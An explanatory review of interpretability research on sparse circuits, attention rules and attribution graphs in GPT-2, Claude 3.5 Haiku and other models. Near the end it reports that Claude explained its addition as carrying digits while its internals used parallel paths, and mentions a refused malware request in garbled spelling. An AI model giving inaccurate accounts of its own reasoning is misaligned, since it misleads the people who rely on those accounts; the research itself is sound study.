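In the third task, a variable called "current" starts as either an empty set or an empty string. When the name appears again, the model has to continue with ".add" for a set or "+=" for a string.

The model appears to do this in two hops. When the code defines the variable with `current = set()`, a head in layer 4 copies the name "current" to the position of `set()`. When "current" appears again, a head in layer 6 attends to `set()`, because that position holds the same name, and copies the type from there. This is nearly the same chain as in an induction head.

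The two heads use seven channels, which have 100 edges to the rest of the model. Gao and colleagues are less confident about this circuit and present it as what they believe the model does. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes such explanations as partial but still predictive of the model's behaviour.

A related task shows why the team pruned with averages instead of activation patching. The variable's name changes from one pair of prompts to the next, but within a pair only the type differs. Swapping activity between the two prompts therefore leaves the name unchanged, so patching can't reveal the parts that copy it. Fixing those parts at their average over all training text erases the name, and the circuit fails.

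### Pruned circuits that differ from the model

Fixing nodes at their averages can put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, which might make a circuit look better than it is. Gao and colleagues argue that this is unlikely, because such a state should harm performance much more often than it helps. That would be reasonable if the program removed nodes at random, but it searches for the removals that give the best result, so it may find a rare combination that helps.

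*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) showed that pruning can produce a circuit for a task the model had no reason to have learned. Drori trained two-layer sparse models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the finding that their circuits are smaller than those of dense models. Drori then pruned a model for a nonsense task, in which the right answer after "when leo went to the woods," was "is", or "when" if the name was a girl's. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes.

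In another task, the model completes sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with a pronoun that matches the first name, here "him". In the prompts Drori used for pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits used only this shortcut and failed when both names had the same gender. The full model still completed 81% of those sentences correctly, so it can't have been relying on the shortcut.

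Pruning changed what some nodes represented. One node separated questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the original. In a pronoun circuit, a head that normally focuses on the name attended equally to every token after pruning, and other nodes compensated by being active only on names.

Part of the cause is the rescaling step before the output. With most nodes removed, the residual stream is weaker and this step amplifies what is left, so a few nodes can have the effect of many. Keeping the scale at its original value made the circuits much larger. It also made them generalise better in one model but worse in another.

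Drori set the removed nodes to zero, while Gao's team set them to their average values. Using averages might have given more faithful circuits, as Drori acknowledges, but the circuit for choosing a pronoun would then have needed about 100 nodes. Drori criticizes the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training itself is useful.

The explanation of the bracket circuit is better supported than the general comparison of circuit sizes. It correctly predicted how the unpruned model would behave on new inputs, a test that many of Drori's circuits failed. The 16-fold difference in size depends on pruned circuits for all 20 tasks, and the team examined only three by hand.

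Causal scrubbing is a stricter test. If an explanation treats two values of a node as equivalent, swapping them shouldn't change the result. Nodes outside the circuit must also be replaceable with any value they take on training text, not just their average. Gao and colleagues report that their circuits don't fully pass this test. A commenter on Drori's post suggests letting an opponent choose which of the supposedly irrelevant nodes to remove. The circuit would then have to work even with the most damaging choice, not just with a lucky combination.

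### Linking sparse models to dense ones

The greatest practical obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Current chips get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, so scattered zeros don't let them skip much work. Barez and colleagues say it is still difficult to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues hope to reach the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020, but they don't expect anyone to build or fully explain a leading model this way.

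They therefore tried to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one. Before every attention and MLP layer, they placed a bridge, a pair of simple translations between the two models' activity. If $h^d$ and $h^s$ are the dense and sparse activity at the same point, training adjusts the translations $f$ and $g$, and the sparse model itself, so that

$$f(h^d) \approx h^s, \qquad g(h^s) \approx h^d.$$

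Training also tests mixtures of the two models. For example, the dense model's first few layers process the input, a bridge translates the result, and the sparse model's remaining layers produce the prediction. The mixture should make nearly the same predictions as the dense model alone. With $L$ layers there are $2^L$ ways to mix the models, but the team trained only on mixtures that switch models once.

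They then used readable channels in the sparse model to change the dense model's behaviour. One channel records whether the opening quote is single or double. Given a string with a double quote, they calculated how this channel would change if the quote were single, translated that change through the bridge and added it to the dense model's activity. The dense model became much more likely to write a single quote. In a second test, they changed a channel that marks lines starting with "if", "while" or "except", which should end in a colon. A colon became more likely, though the effect was weaker.

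These experiments show that the bridges translate the two properties well enough to affect the dense model's answer. The dense model may still compute its answer in different steps, because two models can both store the type of quote and use it differently. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary.

### Descriptions of single weights

In a sparse model, the smallest rule might belong to a single weight. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether they could briefly describe when a weight matters anywhere in the training text, without first choosing a task.

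The researchers set one weight to zero and find the places in a text where the model's predictions change most. A language model reads these places and writes up to 100 short Python functions that might pick them out, such as one that checks whether the current token is "import" or "from". To score a function, the researchers restore the weight only at the places it picks out. If removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010, and restoring it at those places cuts the rise to 0.0001, the function has recovered 90% of the effect. In a second test, they restore the weight everywhere except those places, which should recover very little. A function passes if the first test recovers at least 75% of the effect, the second recovers at most 25%, and the function picks out no more than half of the text.

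The table gives the share of nonzero weights with a description that passed. For the last column, a description passed only if its average score on ten new pieces of text was reliably high.

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao's sparse code model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
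| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for the sparse models, which matches none of these columns. Sparse and dense models still differ clearly, and the difference grows as the test becomes stricter. But by the strictest measure, 85% of the nonzero weights in Gao's model have no reliable description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also conclude that the great majority of all weights have explanations, but they count the zeros, which make up about 99% of the model.

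The successful descriptions show how a neuron's rule can be a sum of narrower ones. One neuron in Gao's model responds mainly to numbers and has nine input weights, with different weights mattering for numbers of one, two or three digits. A neuron in Drori's sparse model seems to detect verbs of speech, such as "whispered". Some of its weights respond to those verbs, but others lower its activation for "thought" and "believed", or respond to commas and full stops. Looking only at when the neuron is active would not reveal how these weights combine.

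The results also depend on what the functions can express. One weight in the quote circuit matters inside an open string. When the functions could use only the current token, the best score for this weight was −0.98, because the same token can occur inside or outside a string. When they could look back eight tokens, the score rose to 0.83. Descriptions of weights that depend on grammar or meaning may fail for the same reason. Even a good description specifies only when a weight matters, not what the model computes with it.

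### Splitting the weights of existing models

Other researchers try to get small circuits from models that already exist. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes extra training that removes most attention connections from a trained model while keeping its original loss. The circuits that explain most of a behaviour are then orders of magnitude smaller.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, rewrite the weights themselves. They approximate a dense matrix $W$ as the product of two matrices, $A$ and $B$, that consist largely of zeros. Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a new unit, which reads some of the inputs, reduces them to one number and writes it to some of the outputs. A program chooses $A$ and $B$ to minimise

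$$\text{average of } \lVert hW - hAB \rVert^2$$

over samples $h$ of the model's real activity, with a limit on the number of nonzero entries.

In GPT-2 Small, Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in this way. Small errors accumulated from layer to layer and gave a loss of 3.90. Further training of the nonzero entries lowered the loss to 3.44. A sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights, about 27 million, had a loss of 3.45. The new method used 20.6 million tokens of text, not counting those used to train the original GPT-2 Small, while the sparse model used 2.9 billion.

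On two of four tasks, the circuits from the two models were similar in size. On the other two, removing the circuits reduced performance in the rewritten GPT-2 but did little damage in the sparse model. Yan and colleagues also tried exact factorisations without zeros. These needed more connections to preserve the same behaviour, so the zeros help beyond the effect of splitting the matrix.

The method also works on a much larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, but there the team replaced only one matrix. Not all the new units are easy to interpret. In a GPT-2 circuit for comparing numbers, Yan and colleagues looked at six of the most important units and linked four to numbers, quantities or measurements. The rewritten GPT-2 keeps about a third as many nonzero weights as the original matrices had, while Gao's sparsest models keep one in 1,000. Following every connection by hand would therefore be much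 harder in the rewritten GPT-2.

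## Written rules for attention features in GPT-2

*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) gives written rules for the outputs of GPT-2's attention heads. It keeps the model's original weights, whereas Yan and colleagues rewrote them so that people could follow the model's connections. GPT-2 small, released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 heads each. Earlier accounts of how features combine mostly took as given which words a head attends to on a particular prompt. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a way to explain this within graphs of single prompts, while Friedman's team looked for rules that apply to any text. Many of the rules require one word to have appeared earlier and another to be the current word, but an earlier word can also cancel the effect of another.

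### Two scores for each rule

Friedman and colleagues describe a head using features from two sparse autoencoders. One splits the residual stream that the head reads into input features, and the other splits the head's result into output features. A rule involves a query feature $q$, which is active at the current word, and a key feature $k$, which is active at an earlier one. It has two scores:

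$$A(q,k) = d_q^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, d_k, \qquad V(k) = d_k^{\top} W_V^{\top} u.$$

Here $d_q$ and $d_k$ are the directions of the two input features, $u$ is the direction of the output feature, and the three matrices $W$ are the head's weights. The attention score $A$ measures how strongly $q$ makes the head attend to words where $k$ is active. The value score $V$ measures how much $k$ adds to the output feature once the head attends to those words.

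If $f_k(x_i)$ is the strength of feature $k$ at position $i$, the activity of the output feature at position $t$ is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i} \sum_k f_k(x_i)\, V(k)\Big), \qquad a_{t,i} \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{q,k} f_q(x_t)\, f_k(x_i)\, A(q,k)\Big),$$

where the attention weights $a_{t,i}$ add up to 1. Apart from constant terms and the autoencoders' errors, this is the head's own arithmetic in another notation.

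Three types of rule follow from the two scores. If both are positive, they give a skip-gram rule, in which other words may come between the key and the later word. For example, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" promotes "English". If the attention score is high but the value score is negative, they give an absence rule, because the output feature requires the key to be absent. For example, "Montreal" followed by "speaks" would suppress "English". When a text contains both kinds of key, they can give a counting rule, in which the outcome depends on how many there are of each.

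### One distractor against several promoting words

Suppose a promoting word has an attention score of 2 and a value of +1, and a distractor has an attention score of 4 and a value of −0.5. These numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores all other words. Alone, the promoting word gets all the attention and the output is +1. With one distractor in the text, it is

$$\frac{e^2 \times 1 + e^4 \times (-0.5)}{e^2 + e^4} \approx \frac{7.4 - 27.3}{7.4 + 54.6} \approx -0.32,$$

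which the ReLU turns into zero. The distractor's value is only half as large, but it gets 88% of the attention.

| Promoting words, with one distractor | Result before the ReLU | Output feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.32 | off |
| 2 | −0.18 | off |
| 3 | −0.07 | off |
| 4 | +0.03 | on |
| 8 | +0.28 | on |

It takes four promoting words to outweigh one distractor, and eight to outweigh two. The words share a fixed total of attention, which produces this counting even though neither of the simple rules contains a number.

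A distractor with a value of zero acts as a gate. If its attention score is 8, it takes 99.8% of the attention and the output falls from 1 to about 0.002. Two heads with such gates can produce a pattern that no sum of skip-gram rules can. Suppose the next letter should be T if the earlier letters were A and C, or B and D, but F if they were A and D, or B and C. If each letter added a fixed amount in favour of T, $A + C$ and $B + D$ would both have to be positive, while $A + D$ and $B + C$ would both have to be negative. This is impossible because both pairs add up to $A + B + C + D$. With gates, one head can let C promote T and D promote F unless B is present, and the other can let C promote F and D promote T unless A is present. This works because the rules inside a head don't simply add, even though the outputs of different heads do.

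### Finding the rules in the weights

Friedman and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder with 2,048 output features for every head. They used an existing autoencoder with 24,576 features for the input features, so each output feature has about 604 million possible query-key pairs. To narrow these down, they took the 100 keys with the highest value scores and, for each key, the 100 queries with the highest attention scores.

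They then ranked the 10,000 remaining pairs in two ways. The first multiplies the two scores and needs no text. The second uses gradients on a small set of texts to measure how much the output feature would change if a pair's attention score changed slightly. Both start from the keys that promote the feature most, so the team had to look for distractors separately.

The table gives some of the scores for three output features of one head in the first layer.

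| Output feature | Key | Value score | Query | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "If … then" | If | 0.139 | then | 0.132 |
| "If … then" | Both | 0.108 | én | 0.076 |
| Vehicles | vehicle | 0.145 | sober | 0.141 |
| Vehicles | truck | 0.096 | sober | 0.118 |
| Web addresses | :// | 0.119 | com | 0.079 |
| Web addresses | twitter | −0.007 | com | 0.097 |

A single pair, an earlier "If" and the current word "then", explains most of the first feature's activity. Explaining the vehicle feature takes a longer list of pairs, because it is active in texts about anything from a car leaving the road to Tesla's Autopilot. The list is still easy to read because any one pair is enough for the feature to be active.

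Ranking by weights can also produce rules that never apply. The two queries listed after "én" for "Both" appear to stand for positions 69 and 81 in a text, but the team's test sequences were only 64 tokens long.

### How well skip-gram rules predict a feature

Friedman and colleagues sampled 100 output features from each head, or 14,400 in all. For each feature, they collected the 100 text passages that activated it most and 100 random passages where it was inactive (the appendix gives 150 of each), and held some out for testing the rules. They predicted that a feature would be active if any pair on its list was present. This rule is an OR of ANDs, like those for Othello-GPT's pattern neurons, and it ignores both the strength of the features and the competition for attention.

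The team judged that around 100 pairs were enough to describe most features well. Precision and recall were both relatively good. Ranking by gradients gave higher recall with fewer pairs, but lower precision. The F1 score was generally lower in later layers, where the rules also needed more pairs.

As a baseline for these scores, a rule that always predicts "active" has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.67, because half of the passages are active. The team set precision to 1 whenever a list never predicted "active", which inflates the precision of very short lists.

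The inactive passages are easy cases too. For the "If … then" feature, a rule requiring only "then" would probably do almost as well as the full rule, since a random position in a text rarely contains "then". Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that random passages seldom come close to matching a rule. A harder test would use passages that contain "then" without an earlier "If".

### Absence rules and the texts that hide them

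The web address feature is normally active on "com" at the end of an address, because the head attends to the "://" before it. Having "twitter" in the text suppresses the feature, and the scores suggest that it does so mainly by drawing attention away from "://". The value score for "twitter" is so close to zero that it would need 17 times as much attention as "://" to outweigh it at equal strength. But autoencoders usually add a fixed bias before the ReLU, so weakening the signal may be enough to turn a feature off.

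To estimate how common absence rules are, the team took the best pair for each output feature and looked for a distractor, meaning another key with a higher attention score for the same query and a negative value score. The share of features with a distractor is over a fourth in the first layer according to the abstract, over a third according to the introduction, and a majority according to the results. The share rises in later layers, according to the appendix, so the lower figures may be for the first layer and the majority for all layers together.

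The definition is easy to meet, though. Only one of 24,576 keys needs to have a slightly negative value, and that key counts even if it never occurs in the same text as the promoting key. In real text, 5–25% of the passages that matched a skip-gram rule also contained the distractor, and the output feature was less active in those passages on average.

For first-layer features, Friedman and colleagues also added copies of the distractor word to the beginning of matching passages. The feature became less active with each extra copy. This is causal evidence, but any added word takes some attention away from the others, and they don't report the same test with neutral words.

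Because "twitter" keeps the web address feature off, the texts that activate the feature most contain only ordinary addresses. Someone labelling the feature from those texts could call it "the end of a web address", which fits them all but is too broad, like "animal" for the unit that responds to pets.

More precise wording doesn't solve this problem. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2026) replaces free-form descriptions with a structured language for patterns in text, but a language model still writes the descriptions from texts that activate the feature. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) uses no texts and calculates from the weights how a feature changes the next layer's queries and keys. Liu and Deng point out that a feature can direct attention without corresponding to any recognisable word.

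### Counting the word "games"

Friedman and colleagues found only a few counting rules. Their main example is a first-layer feature that tends to be more active when "games" appears several times. These are four of the passages they show.

| Passage about | Times "games" appears | Highest activity |
|---|---|---|
| Girls who play video games | 4 | 0.79 |
| Bugs in old computer games | 3 | 0.63 |
| Games for smartwatches | 2 | 0.58 |
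| A team's record in close games | 2 | 0.51 |

The other words in a text also take some attention, so no distractor is needed here. Suppose "games" has an attention score of 2 and a value of 1, and the text contains 20 other words with scores and values of zero. One "games" gives an output of $7.4/(7.4 + 20) \approx 0.27$, and two give about 0.42. As in Gao's bracket circuit, the result depends on the length of the text as well as the count. The four passages also differ in other ways, so changing only the number of times "games" appears would be a better test.

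### Why the rules fit later layers less well

In the first layer, each input comes from a single token, so a rule about features is also a rule about words. In later layers, the input features are the results of earlier rules. A reader can substitute those rules into the later ones to get longer patterns, such as "[a] … [b] … [c]", but the number of patterns grows quickly. Suppose every feature needs 100 pairs. In the second layer, the query and the key of each pair would each have 100 rules, giving $100 \times 100 \times 100$, or a million, patterns. In the third layer, there would be $100 \times 10^6 \times 10^6 = 10^{14}$ patterns. Many of these would be duplicates or contradictions, but absence rules would add further conditions.

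Friedman and colleagues describe this substitution but didn't test it. Their scores for later layers take the model's own input features as given, as Mouton and Davel's trees do with a layer's code. They can substitute rules across GPT-2's MLP layers only by ignoring what those layers do, and they acknowledge that the resulting descriptions are approximate and incomplete.

Other simplifications affect even a single head. The rules use one feature per word, although the attention score sums over all pairs of features active at two words. For example, the pairing of "if" with "then" might raise the score while the distance between them lowers it. The method also assumes that the same key feature determines where the head attends and what it copies. In Gao's quote circuit, one neuron determined where the head attended and another determined what it copied, and induction heads have a similar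 split. A search for key features that score highly on both can miss such combinations.

One head may also be the wrong unit to describe, because a rule for one head would cover only part of a feature that is spread over several heads or layers. An update in the Transformer Circuits Thread reports significant evidence of both kinds of spreading, the first of which is called attention superposition.

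The rules are also incomplete on the output side. The rule in the "English" example ends in a word, but the extracted rules end in an output feature, and the team did not work out which words each feature promotes. Many features may not promote any clear group of words. Liu and Deng looked for such groups in autoencoder features from the residual streams of two Gemma 2 models, and about a quarter of the features met their criteria, though that share depends on the thresholds they chose.

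### Programs that replace attention patterns

Later work has described attention in more detail but has not extended Friedman's rules to the MLP layers. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, split the space in which a head matches queries with keys into a few readable components. They found components for categories of meaning in large language models.

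In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) allowed much longer rules. They showed a language model examples of where a head attends in simple stories and asked it to write a Python program that predicts the pattern from the text alone. The program can use grammar as well as particular words and positions. They collected 1,664 programs, one for every head in four models, then chose the best one for each head from the whole collection.

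For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads, the best program was one written for another head. Hayes and colleagues measured the overlap between the predicted and real attention patterns, where 1 is a perfect match. The average for GPT-2 was 0.69 in the main text and 0.61 in the appendix. Earlier layers were generally harder to describe than later ones, the opposite of Friedman's result. But Hayes's programs predict where a whole head attends, while Friedman's rules predict when one of its output features is active, which also depends on what the head copies.

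Unlike Friedman's team, Hayes and colleagues ran their descriptions in place of the original attention patterns, starting with the best-described heads. In three models, replacing the patterns of up to 30–40% of the heads did not significantly reduce accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

Many of those heads may not matter much. A large share of GPT-2's heads attend mostly to the first token, which is easy to write as a program. When the team removed heads in the same order instead of replacing them, GPT-2's accuracy on the questions was nearly the same until about half of the heads were gone. On a more sensitive measure, predicting the next word of a story, GPT-2 did better with the programs than with the heads removed at every level tested. But the programs supplied only the attention weights, and the model's original weights still determined what each head copied and what the MLP layers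 did with it.

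## Multi-step answers traced through large language models

Attribution graphs reverse the approach of Hayes's programs by keeping the attention patterns that a model produces on one prompt and replacing its MLP layers with readable features. Each graph shows how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer. Anthropic published the method in March 2025 and tried it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its commercial language models. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build and check a graph, and Lindsey and colleagues report most of the examples. In one example, the model recalls two facts in a row, and in another it adds two numbers along separate paths that join at the end.

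### Building a graph for one prompt

The replacement network is a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and, unlike a feature in an ordinary transcoder, can add to the output of every later MLP layer as well as that layer's own. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activities $a^\ell$ and the imitation $\hat y^\ell$ of the MLP's output are

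$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, a^{k}.$$

JumpReLU leaves values above a threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at each token. Its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%.

Errors of this size can change the model's output when the transcoder replaces the MLP layers. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on an 18-layer research model, using prompts that the model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. With the best transcoder in place, the model chose the same next token as the original on half of these prompts.

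The team therefore corrects the replacement separately for each prompt. They run the original model, record its attention weights and the scaling factors in its normalisation steps, and keep both fixed. At every layer and position they also add an error term, which is the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's imitation. These corrections guarantee that the replacement gives exactly the original output on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way. Each error term is a recorded set of numbers, so nobody can trace it further back.

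With attention and scaling fixed, the only nonlinear steps left are the features' own thresholds. The input to a feature $t$ is therefore a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms:

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}, \qquad A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}.$$

Here $a_s$ is the activity of the source, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the sum over all direct routes from the source to the target, through the residual stream or attention heads. Each $A_{s \to t}$ is an edge of the graph.

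Suppose a feature called "say Austin" has a threshold of 2 (the numbers are invented). "Texas" has an activity of 3 and a weight of 0.5, so it contributes 1.5. "Say a capital" contributes 1.2 and an error term contributes −0.2. The total is 2.5, so the feature is on. Without "Texas" the total would be 1.0, and without "say a capital" it would be 1.3, so removing either would turn the feature off.

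A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. To prune it, a program converts the contributions to each feature into shares and multiplies the shares along each path. In the example, "Texas" supplies 1.5 of a total size of 2.9, or 52%. If "Dallas" supplies 80% of the input to "Texas", the path from "Dallas" through "Texas" has a strength of $0.8 \times 0.52 \approx 0.41$. The program adds up the strengths of all paths from each node to the answer and keeps the nodes with the highest totals. Pruning usually removes about nine-tenths of the nodes, and the share of the behaviour that the graph explains falls by about 20%.

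The researchers then label each remaining feature by reading texts that activate it, and group similar features into "supernodes". In one prompt, for example, three features respond to different forms of the word "digital".

Finally, Lindsey and colleagues test the graph in the original model. They usually set a group of features to the opposite of their normal activity and check whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts. This intervention is stronger than ablation and can put the model in a state it would never reach on its own. They also keep attention fixed during these tests and often choose the range of layers with the largest effect. Within that range, the procedure blocks indirect effects, which guarantees some agreement with the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer.

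### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contains an intermediate step, although the model could have memorised the answer from a similar sentence. Features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", while features for "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. The "Texas" features and this group together activate "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues also report a shortcut to the answer alongside this chain.

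Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "say a capital" left "Texas" mostly unchanged, but the model no longer gave a capital. The conditions that the answer be in Texas and that it be a capital therefore come from different parts of the prompt and affect different aspects of the answer.

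The team also built a second graph for the same sentence with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" and found its "California" features. On the Dallas prompt, they then inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". If it had relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, changing the state should have had no such effect. Similar swaps worked for places other than US states, though some needed a stronger intervention. These results show that the step through Texas can control the answer, but they don't measure how much the memorised link normally contributes.

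### Two-step facts in other models

Earlier work had found similar chains without a replacement network. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (*Hopping Too Late*, 2024) used questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where a model has to get from the song to John Lennon and then to Yoko Ono. They left out questions that a model could answer without the song's title or without the word "performer".

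The researchers used a method called Patchscopes to find out when each name appears. It copies the activity at one position into a different prompt, whose wording leads the model to name and describe whatever that activity represents. The table gives the average layer at which a name first became readable, for questions the models answered correctly. The last column covers questions a model got wrong although it knew both facts separately.

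| Model (layers) | Lennon, at "Imagine" | Lennon, at the last word | Ono, at the last word | Failures that back-patching could repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 8.9 | 15.3 | 16.2 | 41–42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 7.7 | 18.2 | 16.9 | 32–36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 8.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 | 39–47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 27.1 | 35.2 | 30.7 | 57–58% |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 | 11.4 | 14.1 | 56–66% |
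| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 | 12.2 | 13.5 | 62–63% |

In every model, the intermediate name appears at the end of the first part of the question before the answer appears at the last word. Biran and colleagues suspected that this order causes failures, because if the first step finishes late, the second must happen in later layers, which may not contain the necessary fact.

Back-patching tests whether models fail these questions because the intermediate name appears too late. It copies the activity at one position in a later layer into the same position in an earlier layer and lets the model continue, so the information passes through the earlier layers a second time. For 32% to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the position, at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. But a model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs, so some of the successes may be luck. The timing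 is also less consistent than the explanation suggests. The intermediate name appeared later in failed questions than in correctly answered ones in four models, but slightly earlier in the other two.

*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) argues instead that the same repairs work because the early layers recall the needed facts too weakly, and putting later activity into them makes recall more likely. Both explanations fit a successful repair, so back-patching alone can't show that the first step came too late.

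*Too Late to Recall* (2025) studies models that read images as well as text. It finds that the language models inside three LLaVA systems recall facts about a named person or thing in early MLP layers, at the position of the name. When a picture replaces the name, these systems fail to use those layers. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B use a similar pathway for names and pictures, so not all models that read images fail this way.

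It is also unclear from the table where the second step gets its input. In three of the four LLaMA models, Lennon became readable at the last word later, on average, than Ono did. The averages cover different sets of questions, but this order would be unexpected if the model first brought Lennon's name to the last word and then looked up his wife there.

Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, tested this directly on Gemma-3-4B-it. They used a Jacobian lens, which links each word to a direction in the residual stream by measuring how small changes at a layer affect the output, averaged over many texts. If $d_o$ and $d_n$ are the directions of length 1 for an old and a new word, a swap changes the activity $h$ at one position to

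$$h' = h - (h \cdot d_o)\, d_o + s\, |h \cdot d_o|\, d_n.$$

The formula removes the part of $h$ that lies along "Texas" and adds a part along "California" that is $s$ times as large. With $s = 4$, a swap at the word "Dallas" in layer 21 changed the answer from "Austin" (92% probability) to "Sacramento" (89%). Across a larger set of questions, swapping the state or country at the city's name could redirect 92–98% of the answers. The state or country was also readable at the answer position, but the model did not use it there. Being able to read a name at some position is therefore not enough to show that the next step depends on it, and this limitation also applies to Biran's experiments.

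Zahedi and colleagues also found the layer at which the answer stops depending on the activity at the country's name. In simpler prompts that ask for a country's capital, they replaced the activity at "Russia" with the activity from the same prompt about Japan. This changed the answer to "Tokyo" when they did it at layers up to 21, but from layer 22 the answer stayed "Moscow" because the relevant information had already been copied to later positions.

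A model may also store a fact in a form that the second step can't use. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) concludes that fine-tuning stores a new fact as an answer to output, while the second step needs it as an entity that it can read. The model combined facts written as entities more often than it combined facts it originally knew. This matches a result from *MicroLens* that, at least in the early layers, the direction that makes a model output a word is almost at right angles to the direction that changes what later tokens read.

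Some models chain facts poorly even when the prompt supplies them. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test that consists of three people's birth years, three statements that someone was born in the same year as one of them, and a question. Models with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, could not reliably beat the 33.3% accuracy expected from guessing, although they almost always answered the one-step version correctly.

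### 36 + 59 along two paths

The Dallas example is mainly a chain, while addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku uses rules that run in parallel. For "36+59=", one path in the graph approximates the sum. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for that combination, which activates another for sums near 92. The other path determines the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a "6 plus 9" feature, which promotes sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths activate features for 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

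Ameisen and colleagues call "6 plus 9" a lookup-table feature because it works like an entry in a memorised addition table. A step like this is necessary for the same reason that no sum of skip-gram rules could separate the letter pairs in the GPT-2 example. A feature that only adds a contribution from each number and is on for $1+4$ and $2+3$ must also be on for $1+3$ or $2+4$, neither of which equals 5. A feature for "the sum is 5" therefore needs earlier features for particular pairs, any one of which can turn it on.

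The team could disrupt each path separately by inhibiting its features. When they inhibited the feature for a first number ending in 6, the last-digit path weakened and the rough path stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98, which ends in the same digit as 9 + 9. Inhibiting the feature for a second number ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. Ameisen and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from the exact numbers. Inhibiting the features for the rough size did not affect the last-digit path.

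The "6 plus 9" feature is also active outside arithmetic problems, for instance in reference lists when the model predicts the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998.

When asked how it had got 95, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph shows the two parallel paths instead of this procedure. Lindsey and colleagues explain that a model learns to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and that it learns to add through a separate process.

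The rules resemble the arithmetic heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found in other models, but the graph also shows how the rules connect. Ameisen's team calls the result a "graph of heuristics" rather than a bag of heuristics.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from the successes, and even these cover only a small part of what the model does.

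A common problem is that the graph doesn't explain why the model attends to a particular word. When a text about Aunt Sally ends in "Aunt", the model writes "Sally" next. The graph contains an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer but doesn't explain why an induction head attended to that word. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the token "B" without explaining how the model chose 1945 over the other years.

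Error terms can also hide the computation. When a prompt asked for malware in deliberately garbled spelling, the model refused, but the team couldn't trace the refusal back to the garbled words because almost all the nodes on them were error terms. A graph also normally includes only active features. Haiku has "can't answer" features that other features switch off when a question is about someone well known. To explain why the model answers, one has to notice that these features are inactive, as with Friedman's absence rules.

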